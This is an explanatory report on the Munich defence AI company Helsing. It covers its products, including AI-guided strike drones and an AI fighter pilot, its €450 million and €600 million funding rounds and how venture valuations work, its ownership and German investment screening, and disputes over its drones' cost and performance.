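# Helsing's €450 million and €600 million funding rounds, 2024–2025

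## Helsing before the rounds, and how venture rounds work

In July 2024 Helsing, a Munich company that makes artificial intelligence (AI) for armed forces, raised €450 million in a round led by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst. The reported valuation, meaning the price the deal put on the whole company, was €5 billion. In June 2025 Helsing raised another €600 million at a reported valuation of €12 billion, in a round led by Prima Materia, the investment firm of Spotify founder Daniel Ek. Helsing announced the amounts and lead investors itself (Helsing, 2024; Helsing, 2025), but both valuations come from the press. Bloomberg reported the €5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Defense technology startup Helsing raises €450M at reported €5B valuation* (2024). The Financial Times reported the €12 billion, and Sraders (2025) confirmed it for the startup news site Sifted in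 *Defence unicorn Helsing raises €600m led by Daniel Ek’s Prima Materia*.

### The company and its products

Torsten Reil, Gundbert Scherf and Niklas Köhler founded Helsing in 2021. Reil had built computer simulations of nervous systems as a doctoral student in zoology at Oxford, and in 2001 he turned that research into NaturalMotion, an animation and games company, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford digital spin-out completes $500m sale*. Scherf had been a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, where he oversaw aerospace and defence, and had served as a special representative in the German defence ministry from 2014 to 2016, according to ICDS's *Gundbert Scherf* (2025). Contrary Research, an investor-run research site, reports that Köhler, the machine learning specialist, had worked on medical AI at Helmholtz Zentrum München, a research centre, and noticed that spotting a drone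 takes much the same methods as spotting a tumour in a CT scan.

Reil traces the idea for Helsing to Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and the weak Western response to it. He also points to 2018, when Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract and he wondered who would do such work if Google's best engineers would not.

Helsing's *Fact sheet* (2025) gives its mission as "Artificial intelligence to serve our democracies", and the company says that it sells only to democracies. Contrary Research reports that Helsing first used *The Economist*'s Democracy Index to decide which countries qualify, but the index was of little help with borderline countries and did not cover the moral standards a country holds itself to in war. The company now uses its own quantitative and qualitative guidelines and a standard internal ethics process, which Helsing's *Dedication To Mission* outlines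 without naming a threshold or any country. Staff discuss hard cases in workshops, and the founders make the final decision. Outsiders can therefore judge the policy only by who has bought from Helsing. Contrary Research lists Germany, Ukraine and Estonia as customers.

Helsing's main product for land forces is Altra, software that connects reconnaissance drones, artillery and strike drones. It combines live data from the drones and human spotters into one shared picture of targets, which soldiers see on ground stations and handheld devices. The software proposes which weapon should engage which target, and operators direct the attack from the ground station. It also automatically corrects artillery fire, according to Helsing's *Altra Recce-Strike Software Platform*. Its selling point is that it shortens the time between seeing a target and hitting it, and reduces each operator's workload.

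Cirra is for electronic warfare, the contest over radar and radio signals. A fighter crew needs to know what kind of radar is tracking the aircraft. The usual method compares the incoming signal with a library of known radar signatures, but it fails when a modern, software-controlled radar changes its signal. Helsing's *Cirra* describes how the system uses deep learning on a computer aboard the jet to classify radars that are not in the library and estimate what they are about to do, and how a ground version analyses the recordings between missions. In 2023 the German defence ministry chose Helsing and Saab's German subsidiary to equip 15 Eurofighters for electronic warfare, and Cirra is going into those aircraft.

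Helsing trains Centaur, an AI pilot, by reinforcement learning, in which the program fights simulated air battles against versions of itself and learns from the results. On 28 May and 3 June 2025, the pilot of a Gripen E, Saab's newest fighter, handed control to Centaur over the Baltic Sea. A human pilot flew a second Gripen as the opponent, beyond visual range. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled when to fire to its pilot, who could take back control at any moment. Helsing (2025) announced the flights on 11 June, six days before the €600 million round.

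In May 2025 Helsing also unveiled the SG-1, an underwater glider that uses software called Lura to listen for ships and submarines, according to Contrary Research. Helsing's HF-1 and HX-2 are strike drones, also called loitering munitions, which are unmanned aircraft that destroy a target by crashing into it and exploding. The HF-1, Helsing's first, is made of plywood. A Ukrainian partner builds the airframe and Helsing supplies the electronics and the AI, according to *Germany sends more UAVs to Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2025). Helsing designed the HX-2 itself. It is an electric drone with X-shaped wings, a weight of about 12 kilograms, a range of up to 100 kilometres and a top speed of around 220 kilometres an hour. With Altra, one operator can control several HX-2s at once, according to Helsing (2024).

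Both drones address the same problem. Russian jamming cuts off the GPS signal and the radio link to the pilot, and an ordinary drone is then lost. Helsing's software compares what the camera sees with stored map data, so that the drone can find its way without either. A Ukrainian crew described the sequence in DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026). The crew flies the HX-2 towards a target that a reconnaissance drone has found, the AI picks the target out, the pilot confirms it, and the drone flies the rest of the way alone. (The crew's commander also said that the HX-2 is vulnerable to electronic warfare, like most drones; its performance is in dispute.)

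### From software to drones

Helsing's original public plans included none of this hardware. When Prima Materia first invested in 2021, Helsing's software was meant to help officers interpret camera and radar data, and the company did not intend the AI to identify targets itself, according to Munich Startup's *Helsing*. As late as September 2023, Helsing (2023) credited its growth to a "software-only approach". Other companies built the aircraft and Helsing supplied the AI inside them, so it did not need factories, raw materials or stock.

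Helsing began working on drone production in late 2023, according to Bloomberg's *AI Startup Helsing Is Now Making Attack Drones For Europe* (2024). That was within a few months of the "software-only" announcement. Sraders dates the turn to the end of 2024, when it became public. In June 2024 Germany announced about €500 million of further military supplies for Ukraine and, as part of that deal, agreed to pay for 4,000 HF-1s. The first 600 had reached Ukraine by mid-January 2025.

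Helsing unveiled the HX-2 drone on 2 December 2024. The company said the drone was already in production and that it aimed to make tens of thousands a year, more cheaply than comparable weapons, but Bloomberg noted that it had not yet signed a contract for any. Ukraine ordered 6,000 in February 2025. An international donor paid for them, which Breaking Defense did not name in *Ukraine orders 6,000 loitering munitions from Germany’s Helsing* (2025); DW later reported that the German government funds the HX-2s going to Ukraine. Helsing had opened its first factory, in southern Germany, by the time of the order. The factory's initial capacity was just over 1,000 drones a month, so the order equalled about half a year of output.

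When Helsing raised the €450 million in July 2024, it still presented itself as a defence AI company and said the money would go into product development and research. It had been working on drones for at least half a year, and the investors presumably knew this, but it had no factory and no weapon of its own design to show. By the €600 million round in June 2025, it had both, along with orders for 10,000 strike drones.

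### How a venture round works

A young company that spends faster than it earns can raise money by selling shares to venture capital funds, which pool money from investors such as pension funds, universities and wealthy families. It does this in rounds, usually a small "seed" round and then Series A, B, C and so on. Helsing's July 2024 round was its Series C and its June 2025 round its Series D. The shares are usually new, so the cash goes to the company and not to its existing owners. One fund, the lead investor, negotiates the price and terms and usually puts in a large part of the money. The other investors decide whether to join.

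In a hypothetical company, the founders own all 8 million shares, and a fund agrees that the company is worth €80 million before the investment. This pre-money valuation makes each share worth €10. The fund invests €20 million and receives 2 million new shares. The company now has 10 million shares and a post-money valuation of €100 million, which is the original €80 million plus the €20 million in cash. The fund owns 20%. The founders' stake has fallen from 100% to 80%, which is called dilution, but their 8 million shares are still worth €80 million.

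Two years later business is good, and a second fund invests €50 million at a pre-money valuation of €200 million. Each share now costs €20, twice the earlier price. This increase is called the step-up. If the company has issued no other shares in between, the step-up equals the new pre-money valuation divided by the old post-money valuation (200 / 100 = 2). The second fund gets 2.5 million new shares, and the post-money valuation is €250 million. The first fund's stake shrinks from 20% to 16%, but its value on paper doubles from €20 million to €40 million.

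The €250 million post-money figure includes the second fund's cash, so comparing it with the earlier €100 million would wrongly suggest that the first fund had made two and a half times its money. Press reports often omit whether a valuation includes the new money. If Helsing's €12 billion valuation of June 2025 is post-money, the company was worth €11.4 billion before the €600 million round.

A valuation of this kind is also weaker evidence of a company's worth than a stock market price. It multiplies the price a few investors paid for each of the newest shares by the total number of shares, including the large majority that nobody was trading. The newest shares often carry rights that older ones lack, such as letting their holders be repaid first if the company is sold at a low price, so the calculation tends to overstate the company's value.

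The fund has not earned anything yet either. It gets its return when it sells its shares, typically when another company buys the whole business or after the business lists on a stock exchange. If a buyer pays €500 million for the invented company and all shares rank equally, the first fund's 16% brings in €80 million, four times what it invested. If the buyer pays only €100 million, the same as the post-money valuation in the first round, the fund gets €16 million and loses money because dilution has reduced its stake.

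Reil has been through such a sale. Zynga, the American maker of *FarmVille*, announced in January 2014 that it was buying NaturalMotion for $527 million. NaturalMotion's shareholders and option holders were due $391 million in cash and about 39.8 million Zynga shares, some of them reserved for employees who stayed on, according to WilmerHale's *NaturalMotion Acquired by Zynga for $527 Million* (2014). The venture firm Balderton Capital was one of NaturalMotion's backers, according to City AM's *British gaming firm NaturalMotion snapped up by Zynga for $527m*. The University of Oxford, also a shareholder, expected more than £30 million. Because part of the price was in Zynga shares, the sellers' final return depended on how Zynga did afterwards.

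### The rounds of 2021 and 2023

Helsing raised its first outside money in the spring of 2021, in a seed round of €8.5 million from investors including Robert Gentz and Rubin Ritter of the online retailer Zalando. The Series A followed in November and raised €102.5 million, of which Prima Materia supplied €100 million, according to YPOG (2021), the law firm that advised Helsing. Ek joined the company's advisory board, and musicians protested the investment. Munich Startup put the valuation at more than €400 million, for a company less than a year old with about 70 employees.

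Such a deal can still need government approval after it is announced. Under foreign investment review, governments can examine and block foreign purchases of stakes in sensitive companies, such as weapons makers. Prima Materia's investment was still awaiting official approval in late January 2022, eleven weeks after the announcement, according to its lawyers at Raue (2022). The 2024 and 2025 rounds were also subject to approval.

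In September 2023 General Catalyst led Helsing's €209 million Series B. Saab, the Swedish maker of the Gripen, joined as a strategic investor, meaning one that wants the technology as well as a return. It paid €75 million in cash for 5% of Helsing and signed a cooperation agreement with the company. Helsing declined to disclose its valuation, according to Sifted's *Defence startup Helsing raises €209m in Series B round* (2023), but the price Saab paid implies a valuation of €1.5 billion.

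SiliconANGLE's *Amid AI funding surge, defense technology startup Helsing raises €209M* (2023) also gives €1.5 billion, but as a pre-money valuation. On a simple count, the two cannot both be right. A pre-money valuation of €1.5 billion would have made the company worth about €1.71 billion after the round, and €75 million would have bought only 4.4% of it. Saab was a party to the deal, so its numbers are more reliable, and €1.5 billion was probably the post-money valuation. Employees' share options may have been counted differently in the two valuations, which could explain a gap of this size.

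| Round | Announced | Amount | Lead investor | Reported valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Spring 2021 | €8.5 million | Not named | Not reported |
| Series A | November 2021 | €102.5 million | Prima Materia | Over €400 million |
| Series B | September 2023 | €209 million | General Catalyst | €1.5 billion |
| Series C | July 2024 | €450 million | General Catalyst | €5 billion |
| Series D | June 2025 | €600 million | Prima Materia | €12 billion |

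Helsing's announcements confirm every amount from Series A onwards. The first four rounds add up to €770 million, the same total Bloomberg gave in December 2024. The Series D brings the sum to €1.37 billion, more than three quarters of which came from the two rounds of 2024 and 2025.

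## Who invested in the two rounds, and who owns the company

Helsing announced its Series C on 11 July 2024 and its Series D on 17 June 2025. Each round had seven investors.

| | July 2024 (Series C) | June 2025 (Series D) |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | €450 million | €600 million |
| Lead investor | General Catalyst | Prima Materia |
| Other investors | Elad Gil, Accel, Saab, Lightspeed, Plural, Greenoaks | Lightspeed, Accel, Plural, General Catalyst, Saab, BDT & MSD Partners |

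Most of these are venture capital firms. Elad Gil is an American investor who runs his own fund. BDT & MSD Partners, an American merchant bank, was the only new investor in 2025. The other six had all invested before. One of them, Prima Materia, had also joined the 2023 round, according to Taylor Wessing (2023), General Catalyst's lawyers at the time.

Helsing said in 2024 that the money for product development and research would go especially into protecting European sovereignty, including NATO's eastern flank. In 2025 it spoke more vaguely of investing in "European technological sovereignty" and of innovation in "all-domain" defence (land, sea and air), and gave no breakdown.

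The lead investors gave similar reasons for investing. In 2024, Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, General Catalyst's head of Europe, praised the team's urgency, pointed to the return of war to European soil, and said she expected Helsing to become a "global category leader". Ek said in 2025 that Europe urgently needed to invest in advanced technology for its strategic autonomy. Sraders reported that he also told the Financial Times that AI, mass and autonomy were now driving the battlefield. Neither investor mentioned revenue, orders or an expected return.

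### What each investor paid

Helsing did not disclose how much each investor contributed or what rights, such as being repaid first in a sale, came with the new shares.

The 2025 round combined equity with "other forms of financing", according to Sraders, citing the Financial Times. Those could be loans, or notes that convert into shares later. If the whole €600 million had bought shares at a post-money valuation of €12 billion, the investors would have received 5% of Helsing. With some of it in another form, they may have received less.

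Reports that Ek personally invested €600 million are unsupported. The headline of The Fader's *Spotify’s Daniel Ek secures €600 million investment in A.I military drone company* (2025) links the whole sum to Ek, but the text says his firm, Prima Materia, led the round. Six other investors took part, and Spotify was not among those Helsing named. Prima Materia is also not just Ek, who founded it with Shakil Khan, an early Spotify investor.

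*Defence start-up Helsing secures €600m in new investment round*, a Reuters report published by Baird Maritime, comes closest to giving a figure for Prima Materia's investment. It says the firm "doubled its investment" in Helsing. Taken literally, this would mean at least another €100 million, because the firm had invested that much in 2021 and an unknown amount in 2023. But Reuters may only have been paraphrasing Ek, whose statement used the phrase "doubling down on our investment".

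### The shareholders in January 2025

The best evidence on ownership dates from between the two rounds. In spring 2025, Sifted published a list of Helsing's ten largest shareholders, based on a late January 2025 document from the German company register. Prima Materia and Saab confirmed their stakes, and Helsing declined to comment.

| Shareholder | Stake |
|---|---|
| Prima Materia | 16.83% |
| Gundbert Scherf | 14.68% |
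| Niklas Köhler | 14.55% |
| Torsten Reil | 14.37% |
| General Catalyst | 11.94% |
| Saab | 5.31% |
| Elad Gil | 3.45% |
| Finance 1805 | 2.5% |
| Accel | 2.22% |
| Lightspeed | 1.36% |

The founders hold their shares through their own companies, and Reil also holds some in his own name. General Catalyst had another 0.70% through La Famiglia, a Berlin fund that merged with it in 2023. Finance 1805 is a Swiss-registered company whose owner Sifted did not identify. Its stake in the filing was 3.04%, but the bank that looks after the shares told Sifted it was now 2.5%. Sifted left out the shares Helsing holds in itself.

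The three founders together had 43.6%, and with Prima Materia they had just over 60%.

Accel and Lightspeed first bought into Helsing in the 2024 round, so the list also allows a rough estimate of what they paid. At a valuation of €5 billion, Accel's 2.22% would have cost about €110 million and Lightspeed's 1.36% about €70 million. The true amounts were probably somewhat lower, since valuations usually count staff options and the register does not. The method does not work for General Catalyst or Saab, which already owned shares, and it would give a misleading figure for any investor that had bought shares from an existing owner at a different price.

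### Investors with a second role

Saab is both a shareholder in Helsing and a business partner. It works with Helsing on the German Eurofighters, and it supplied the Gripen in which Centaur flew two weeks before the Series D. If Helsing's software makes Saab's aircraft better, Saab gains from selling the aircraft as well as from its shares. Saab bought 5% of Helsing in 2023 and held slightly more than that in January 2025, so it seems to have bought enough shares in the 2024 round to avoid dilution. Helsing did not name Saab among the investors in its July 2026 round.

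Zu Fürstenberg represents General Catalyst on the board. Helsing (2026) lists six other members: Denis Mercier, a retired French air force general; the three founders; and two co-chairmen, Ek and the former Airbus chief executive Tom Enders. Two of the seven members come from the firms that led the 2024 and 2025 rounds.

Ek's position is the most awkward because he had an interest on both sides of the deal. The June 2025 announcement names him as both founder of Prima Materia and chairman of Helsing. A company selling new shares wants a high price so that it gives up a smaller stake for the same money, while the lead investor wants a low price. At a pre-money valuation of €11.4 billion, €600 million buys 5% of Helsing, but at €5.4 billion it would have bought 10%, and the other shareholders would have borne most of the extra dilution.

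Prima Materia also had a reason to want a high price, because it already owned nearly 17% of the company. The price it helped to set more than doubled the paper value of that stake, from about €840 million at the 2024 valuation to about €1.9 billion at the €11.4 billion valuation. Whether this outweighed its interest in buying new shares at a low price depends on how many it bought, which is not public.

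Companies usually deal with such conflicts by keeping the director concerned out of the vote or by relying on a new investor to confirm the price. BDT & MSD Partners could have provided that confirmation, but Helsing disclosed neither the size nor the terms of the firm's investment. Helsing also didn't say in its announcement how the board handled Ek's double role. This doesn't show that the price was wrong, but it makes the €12 billion valuation weaker evidence of what an independent buyer would have paid than if a new investor had led the round.

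### Government approval

The economics ministry had to approve the 2024 round, according to Latham & Watkins (2024), Gil's lawyers. For the 2025 round, Helsing mentioned only "certain approvals", and its lawyers, YPOG (2025), mentioned only "regulatory approval". The approvals for 2025 may have included clearance from competition authorities. BLOMSTEIN, a law firm that has advised Helsing on successive rounds, had specialists in foreign investment and merger control working on the 2026 round.

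Germany reviews foreign investment in companies that make military goods more strictly than in most others. Since 2021 the stricter review has covered everything in the military section of the country's export control list, according to the official gazette, the Bundesanzeiger (2021). It applies when a foreign buyer gains control, directly or indirectly, of at least 10% of the voting rights. Buyers from other EU countries are included, according to the DIHK, the umbrella organisation of the German chambers of commerce. Swedish investors such as Prima Materia and Saab are therefore subject to it, as are American funds.

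The foreign buyer normally has to notify the economics ministry, according to a government bill submitted to the Bundestag, the German parliament. The ministry then has two months to decide whether to open a review, and four months to prohibit or restrict the purchase, according to the Bundestag's research service. The parties cannot complete the purchase until they have approval. Reviews can run longer, and the ministry can attach conditions instead of blocking a deal, according to Gleiss Lutz's *German Defence Ministry Issues Rare Public Guidance on Foreign Investment Screening*.

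The economics ministry leads the review, but the defence ministry advises it on defence companies. In January 2026 the defence ministry published the questions it considers. It asks whether a sale could endanger supplies to the German armed forces and whether military know-how could reach a non-allied state. It also looks at where the investor makes its decisions, how important the product is or could become, and whether the company protects its technology, for instance by keeping its data servers in the EU. Gleiss Lutz says much of this was already established practice, so the questions are a reasonable guide to how officials would have assessed Helsing's earlier rounds.

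Neither Helsing nor the ministry appears to have published a clearance date for either round. Accel and Lightspeed were in the shareholder register by late January 2025, so the 2024 round must have closed by then, and approval probably came within about six months of the announcement. The evidence that the 2025 round was approved is less direct. Helsing closed another, larger round in July 2026, which it could hardly have done while the 2025 round was still awaiting approval.

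The 10% threshold also limits what the review can show about foreign ownership. Several American funds could each buy 3% without reaching the threshold, provided they were not acting together.

### Is Helsing European-owned?

Helsing tells European governments that they should not depend on the United States for military AI, so its shareholders' nationality matters to its business. In May 2026 an unnamed source told the Financial Times that Helsing would remain almost 80% European-owned after its next round, according to SiliconANGLE's *German defense tech startup Helsing in talks over $1.2B funding round* (2026). The Next Web's *Helsing raises $1.8bn at an $18bn valuation* attributes a figure of about 80% to Reil. When the round closed in July, Helsing called itself "predominantly European-owned" and gave no percentage. White & Case, the law firm that advised Lightspeed and General Catalyst,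 wrote "majority European-owned", which could mean anything above 50%.

According to the January 2025 shareholder list, Prima Materia, the founders and Saab together owned about 66% of Helsing. The American investors on the list owned almost 20%, counting La Famiglia as part of General Catalyst. Finance 1805, Helsing itself and smaller holders owned the remaining share of nearly 15%. If all of those holders were European, the total European share was about 80%.

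Helsing has since sold new shares twice, up to 5% of the company in 2025 and about 10% in 2026. Even if non-Europeans bought all of those shares and also owned the whole unidentified 15%, the European holders on the list would still have about 56%, as long as they had sold none of their shares. The claim of a European majority therefore looks sound.

The 80% figure is probably out of date. If it described Helsing before the 2026 round, and nearly all the new money came from North America, the European share is now about 72%. If it already allowed for the $1.2 billion that Helsing was then seeking, the share is about 77%, because the company raised $1.8 billion instead. These estimates count each fund by its home country, although its own investors may be elsewhere.

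The Next Web argues that a company "this reliant on American capital" may struggle to keep presenting itself as Europe's sovereign answer. It cites JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and the Canada Pension Plan as three of the largest new investors in 2026. The pension plan is Canadian, but the description of the new money is broadly right, because Dragoneer and Lightspeed, which led the round, are both American.

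Whether this matters depends more on control than on ownership. The founders and Prima Materia together owned just over 60% of the company in January 2025. After dilution from two rounds, they would still own about 52%, not counting the shares Prima Materia bought in 2025. If they vote together, the American investors cannot outvote them. Only one of the seven board members, zu Fürstenberg, comes from an American investment firm.

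But investors can also have influence through contracts. A venture investor with a small stake often has the right to veto a sale of the company or the issue of new shares, and Helsing has not published its agreements with shareholders. osna.fm's *German Defence Ministry Says Peter Thiel's Minor Stake Won't Halt 540 M€* reports the German defence minister's response when members of parliament objected to Thiel's stake in Stark, a rival drone maker. The minister, Boris Pistorius, said that "operational influence" or a controlling minority would be a very different matter from a single-digit stake without such influence. Based on public information, the American investors in Helsing are closer to having a small stake without influence, though General Catalyst, which has a board member and held more than 10% in January 2025, is less passive than the rest.

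### The European company and the staff share scheme

On 2 June 2025, two weeks before it announced the Series D, Helsing became a Societas Europaea (SE), a type of company under EU law. The SE is the group's top holding company. Helsing (2025) said that the new form reflected its European identity and would make it easier to expand and to manage its operations in several countries. An SE can have shareholders from anywhere, so the change is not evidence of European ownership. Bloomberg noted that companies often take this step before listing on a stock exchange, according to a summary of its report in Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Pension fund joins US$1.8 billion funding round for defence startup*.

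Helsing also said in June 2025 that the conversion would not affect employees. But in May 2026 it asked current and former staff to exchange their share options for virtual ones, and told Bloomberg that the new corporate form had made this necessary.

An ordinary option gives an employee the right to buy a share at a price fixed in advance. If the price is €10 and the share is worth €50 when the employee uses the option, the employee owns a share worth €40 more than it cost. A virtual option pays money linked to the share price and never turns into a share. Under Helsing's new scheme, employees receive the payout if the company lists on a stock exchange. The payout is taxed as ordinary income, and the options usually carry no voting rights.

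Several current and former employees contacted lawyers to oppose the switch. Helsing said that the "vast majority" accepted it, that it had told them to take independent legal advice, and that the new scheme let former option holders keep sharing in the company's growth. Frederik Mijnhardt, who runs Secfi, a wealth manager for startup employees, told Bloomberg that virtual schemes are simpler for companies but rarely good for staff, and that startups at Helsing's stage seldom use them. The switch benefits existing shareholders because employees who accepted it will not dilute them by turning those options into shares. Helsing will instead owe those employees money if it goes public.

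## What the valuations rested on, and how they have held up

Helsing announced neither valuation, so calculations must rely on press figures of about €5 billion for July 2024 and €12 billion for June 2025. Contrary Research puts the earlier figure at €4.95 billion. This is probably a post-money valuation, because subtracting the €450 million raised leaves exactly €4.5 billion, a round number of the sort that companies and investors agree on. The same method does not show whether the €12 billion includes the €600 million raised in 2025.

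The table treats all four valuations as post-money and assumes that all the money bought new shares.

| Round | Pre-money | Post-money | Stake sold | Share price compared with previous round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | €1.29 billion | €1.5 billion | 13.9% | Not calculated |
| July 2024 | €4.5 billion | €4.95 billion | 9.1% | 3.0 times |
| June 2025 | €11.4 billion | €12 billion | 5% | 2.3 times |
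| July 2026 | €14.4 billion | €16 billion | 10% | 1.2 times |

Helsing's valuation rose by a factor of 2.4 between the 2024 and 2025 rounds (12 / 4.95), but its share price rose by a factor of only about 2.3 (11.4 / 4.95), because €600 million of the €12 billion was new cash. If Helsing also issued shares between the rounds, for example to staff, the share price rose by less. If the €12 billion was a pre-money figure, the share price rose by a factor of 2.4 and the 2025 investors received slightly under 4.8% of the company.

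### What Helsing was earning

Neither valuation had much to do with current sales. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, estimates Helsing's revenue at €1.2 million in 2022 and €9.6 million in 2023. On that estimate, investors in the July 2024 round valued Helsing at more than 500 times its 2023 revenue. Sacra attributes the figures to "the company's German annual accounts" without saying which Helsing company filed them, so the figures may leave out part of the group. Even if the true revenue was five times as high, the valuation was still more than 100 times revenue.

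At the end of 2024, customers had paid one subsidiary, Helsing Germany GmbH, €67.4 million in advance for things it had not yet delivered, according to Helsing's *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2024*. The subsidiary owed its suppliers another €16.2 million and its shareholders €41.3 million. Its total liabilities had grown from €9.1 million to €136.8 million within a year. Helsing's *Jahresabschluss zum Geschäftsjahr vom 01.01.2022 bis zum 31.12.2022* lists total liabilities of €3.2 million at the end of 2022. The subsidiary carried a loss of €49.3 million forward into 2025. It probably made most of that loss in 2024, since a business with so little debt a year earlier had little to finance large losses with.

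This looks like a company starting mass production. The timing fits Germany's agreement to buy 4,000 HF-1 strike drones for Ukraine, although the accounts do not name the customers. The advances are good evidence of demand because governments had already paid them, but they equalled only about 1.4% of the €4.95 billion valuation. The subsidiary had only 30 employees on average and did not disclose its revenue, so its loss is not a reliable measure of the group's.

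The group's revenue for 2024 and 2025 does not appear to be public, and the parent company's accounts are unlikely to show it. Helsing SE's entry in the German parliament's lobby register, Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), links to accounts for 2024 in a file whose name includes "Platinum 11 SE". That is probably the old name of a shelf company, an empty company set up to be sold, which Helsing used to change its legal form in 2025. If so, the accounts cover a year in which the company had no business.

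### Why investors paid for expected orders

Venture investors price a company on what it may become, so last year's revenue hardly affects the valuation. Suppose an investor sees a one in five chance that Helsing will one day be worth €60 billion and expects to get nothing otherwise. The average outcome is €12 billion, which would be a fair valuation before allowing for the years of waiting and the profit the investor wants. A modest change in either the probability or the size of the possible success can move that valuation by billions.

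Military revenue also arrives late. Germany chose Helsing and Saab for the Eurofighter's electronic warfare upgrade in June 2023, but Helsing and Saab's German subsidiary did not sign a contract to put Helsing's software into the system until November 2025, according to Sacra. The contract is worth a "three-digit million Euro" sum over three years. An investor who had waited for the revenue would have missed both funding rounds. Paul Kwan of General Catalyst, quoted by Contrary Research, instead cited Helsing's selection for the Eurofighter and for the AI in the Future Combat Air System (a planned European fighter programme), along with an agreement with Ukraine's government. He called Helsing the fastest new defence company to win a "program of record", a programme with its own line in a military budget.

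The possible profits are higher than in ordinary defence work, too. Traditionally a government orders a weapon, pays for its development and adds a margin, typically 5–10%. Helsing pays for development itself and sells the finished product at a fixed price, aiming for a margin of 40–50%, according to Sacra. If no government buys, the investors bear the loss. This is why the company needs so much capital before it has sales to match, and Industriemagazin's *3,4 Milliarden Euro gegen die alte Rüstungsindustrie* describes it as still working this way in October 2026. (The headline's €3.4 billion is probably a dollar figure. Helsing's rounds add up to about €3 billion.)

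### What changed between July 2024 and June 2025

The biggest change was outside the company. Contrary Research puts European military funding at €326 billion at the end of 2024, when 16 EU countries met NATO's target of spending 2% of GDP on defence, up from four in 2021. Donald Trump's election increased the pressure on Europe to manage without American protection, and the EU proposed €800 billion of new military investment. Much of this spending was still only promised. When the French government fell in December 2024, for instance, France kept its 2024 budget, without the planned defence increase. But investors trying to estimate Helsing's sales in 2030 cared mainly about the promised spending.

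Helsing had also become a weapons maker, with Ukraine's order for 6,000 HX-2 drones in February 2025. The price of that order is not public, but it can be roughly estimated from a later German purchase. Germany agreed to pay about €270 million for 4,300 HX-2s, or about €63,000 each, according to Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement*. At that price, Ukraine's order would have been worth about €380 million, though it may well have been worth less because the German sum could include equipment and training. Helsing's value before new money rose by €6.45 billion between the two rounds, which the order can explain only if investors expected many more to follow.

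The Gripen flights shortly before the round showed that Centaur, Helsing's AI pilot, could control a real fighter. Until then it had trained mainly in simulation, for the equivalent of more than 500,000 hours, and in May Contrary Research described most of the work as internal. But the flights were a demonstration rather than a sale, and they may have come too late to affect the price, since investors usually agree the terms of a round some weeks before the company announces it.

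In the same month as the round, Helsing announced that it was buying Grob Aircraft, a manufacturer with about 275 employees, which gave it the means to build airframes itself. The first result was the CA-1 Europa, an unmanned combat aircraft that combines a Grob airframe with Centaur and that Helsing wants to have in operation within four years. Governments pay far more for a whole aircraft than for the software inside it, so the purchase increased Helsing's potential sales, but it also raised its running costs. Helsing, which had once advertised having no factories, has kept expanding into hardware. It agreed to buy Blue Ocean, an Australian maker of underwater drones, opened a factory in Plymouth in November 2025 as part of a £350 million commitment to Britain, and is planning a satellite network with Kongsberg of Norway.

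### The complaints about the drones

In April 2025, two months before the round that valued Helsing at €12 billion, Bloomberg reported an alleged price of €16,700 for the HF-1, against €2,200 for a similar drone. Contrary Research, whose parent firm has invested in Helsing's American competitor Anduril, lists complaints about glitchy targeting software and steep mark-ups, and cites a Ukrainian military blogger who called the HF-1 primitive. It also lists departures of senior staff and the collapse of a partnership with Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms maker. Helsing denied the allegations and said that its systems had received positive evaluations across more than 100 missions and met procurement standards in Germany and Ukraine.

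That reply does not explain why the HF-1 should cost over seven times as much as a similar drone. The best justification would be that it hits more often. If jamming stops nine in ten €2,200 drones and the tenth reaches its target, each hit costs €22,000. An HF-1 at €16,700 that hits eight times in ten costs slightly less, about €21,000 per hit. But if the cheap drone hits three times in ten, its cost per hit falls to about €7,300, and even an HF-1 that never missed would cost more than twice that. These hit rates are invented, and Helsing has not published the HF-1's real hit rate in combat. The investors in the June round could have asked for it privately.

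In its second critical report, on 19 January 2026, Bloomberg described faults at launch and missing AI functions in the HX-2 drone, and said that Ukraine was holding off on new orders. Helsing (2026) replied the same day that more than six Ukrainian units had made "concrete requests" for the drone, and that the unit that had tested it at the front wanted over 1,000 more. The company said that the army had approved the HX-2 for frontline use and listed it in a central ordering system, and that it was delivering several hundred a month. It also claimed hit rates at or very close to 100% in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya.

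Helsing's reply is stronger on demand than on performance. The statement does not mention launches or the missing functions, and a high hit rate on a test range is weak evidence of how the drone performs at a front where Russian units are jamming. Units can request a drone that nobody has agreed to pay for, so both accounts of Ukraine's interest could be true. Soldiers may have wanted the drone while the people who place the orders waited. The delivery figure is also modest, as deliveries to Ukraine were running well below the first factory's initial capacity nearly a year after the country's order.

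### The German order

Five weeks later Helsing won its first large order for the HX-2 from the German armed forces. The parliament's budget committee approved it on 25 February 2026, along with an order of equal value for the Virtus, a strike drone from the Berlin company Stark Defence. The defence ministry confirmed the approval on its website, according to Janes. C4ISRNet's *Once reluctant Germany goes big on one way attack drones* (2026) values each order at €268 million. The Financial Times obtained the procurement papers and reported €269 million, according to Resilience Media. A report by the news agency dpa, *Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026), gives a total of €540 million. The differences are due to rounding.

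The larger figures in the press refer to a framework contract, which has a firm first order and options that the buyer need not use. In the procurement papers, Helsing's options could take the total to €1.46 billion. The Bundestag's budget committee capped this at €1 billion per company and required a new vote for anything beyond that, according to Security.Table's *Bundestag’s Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026). Großwald also describes the €1 billion as a limit on the total, but C4ISRNet describes it as coming on top of the first order. Options below the limit also depend on the drones proving technically mature. Helsing could therefore count only on the first order of about €269 million, or 2% of its €12 billion valuation. If Germany used every option up to the limit, sales would reach 8% of the valuation, spread over several years.

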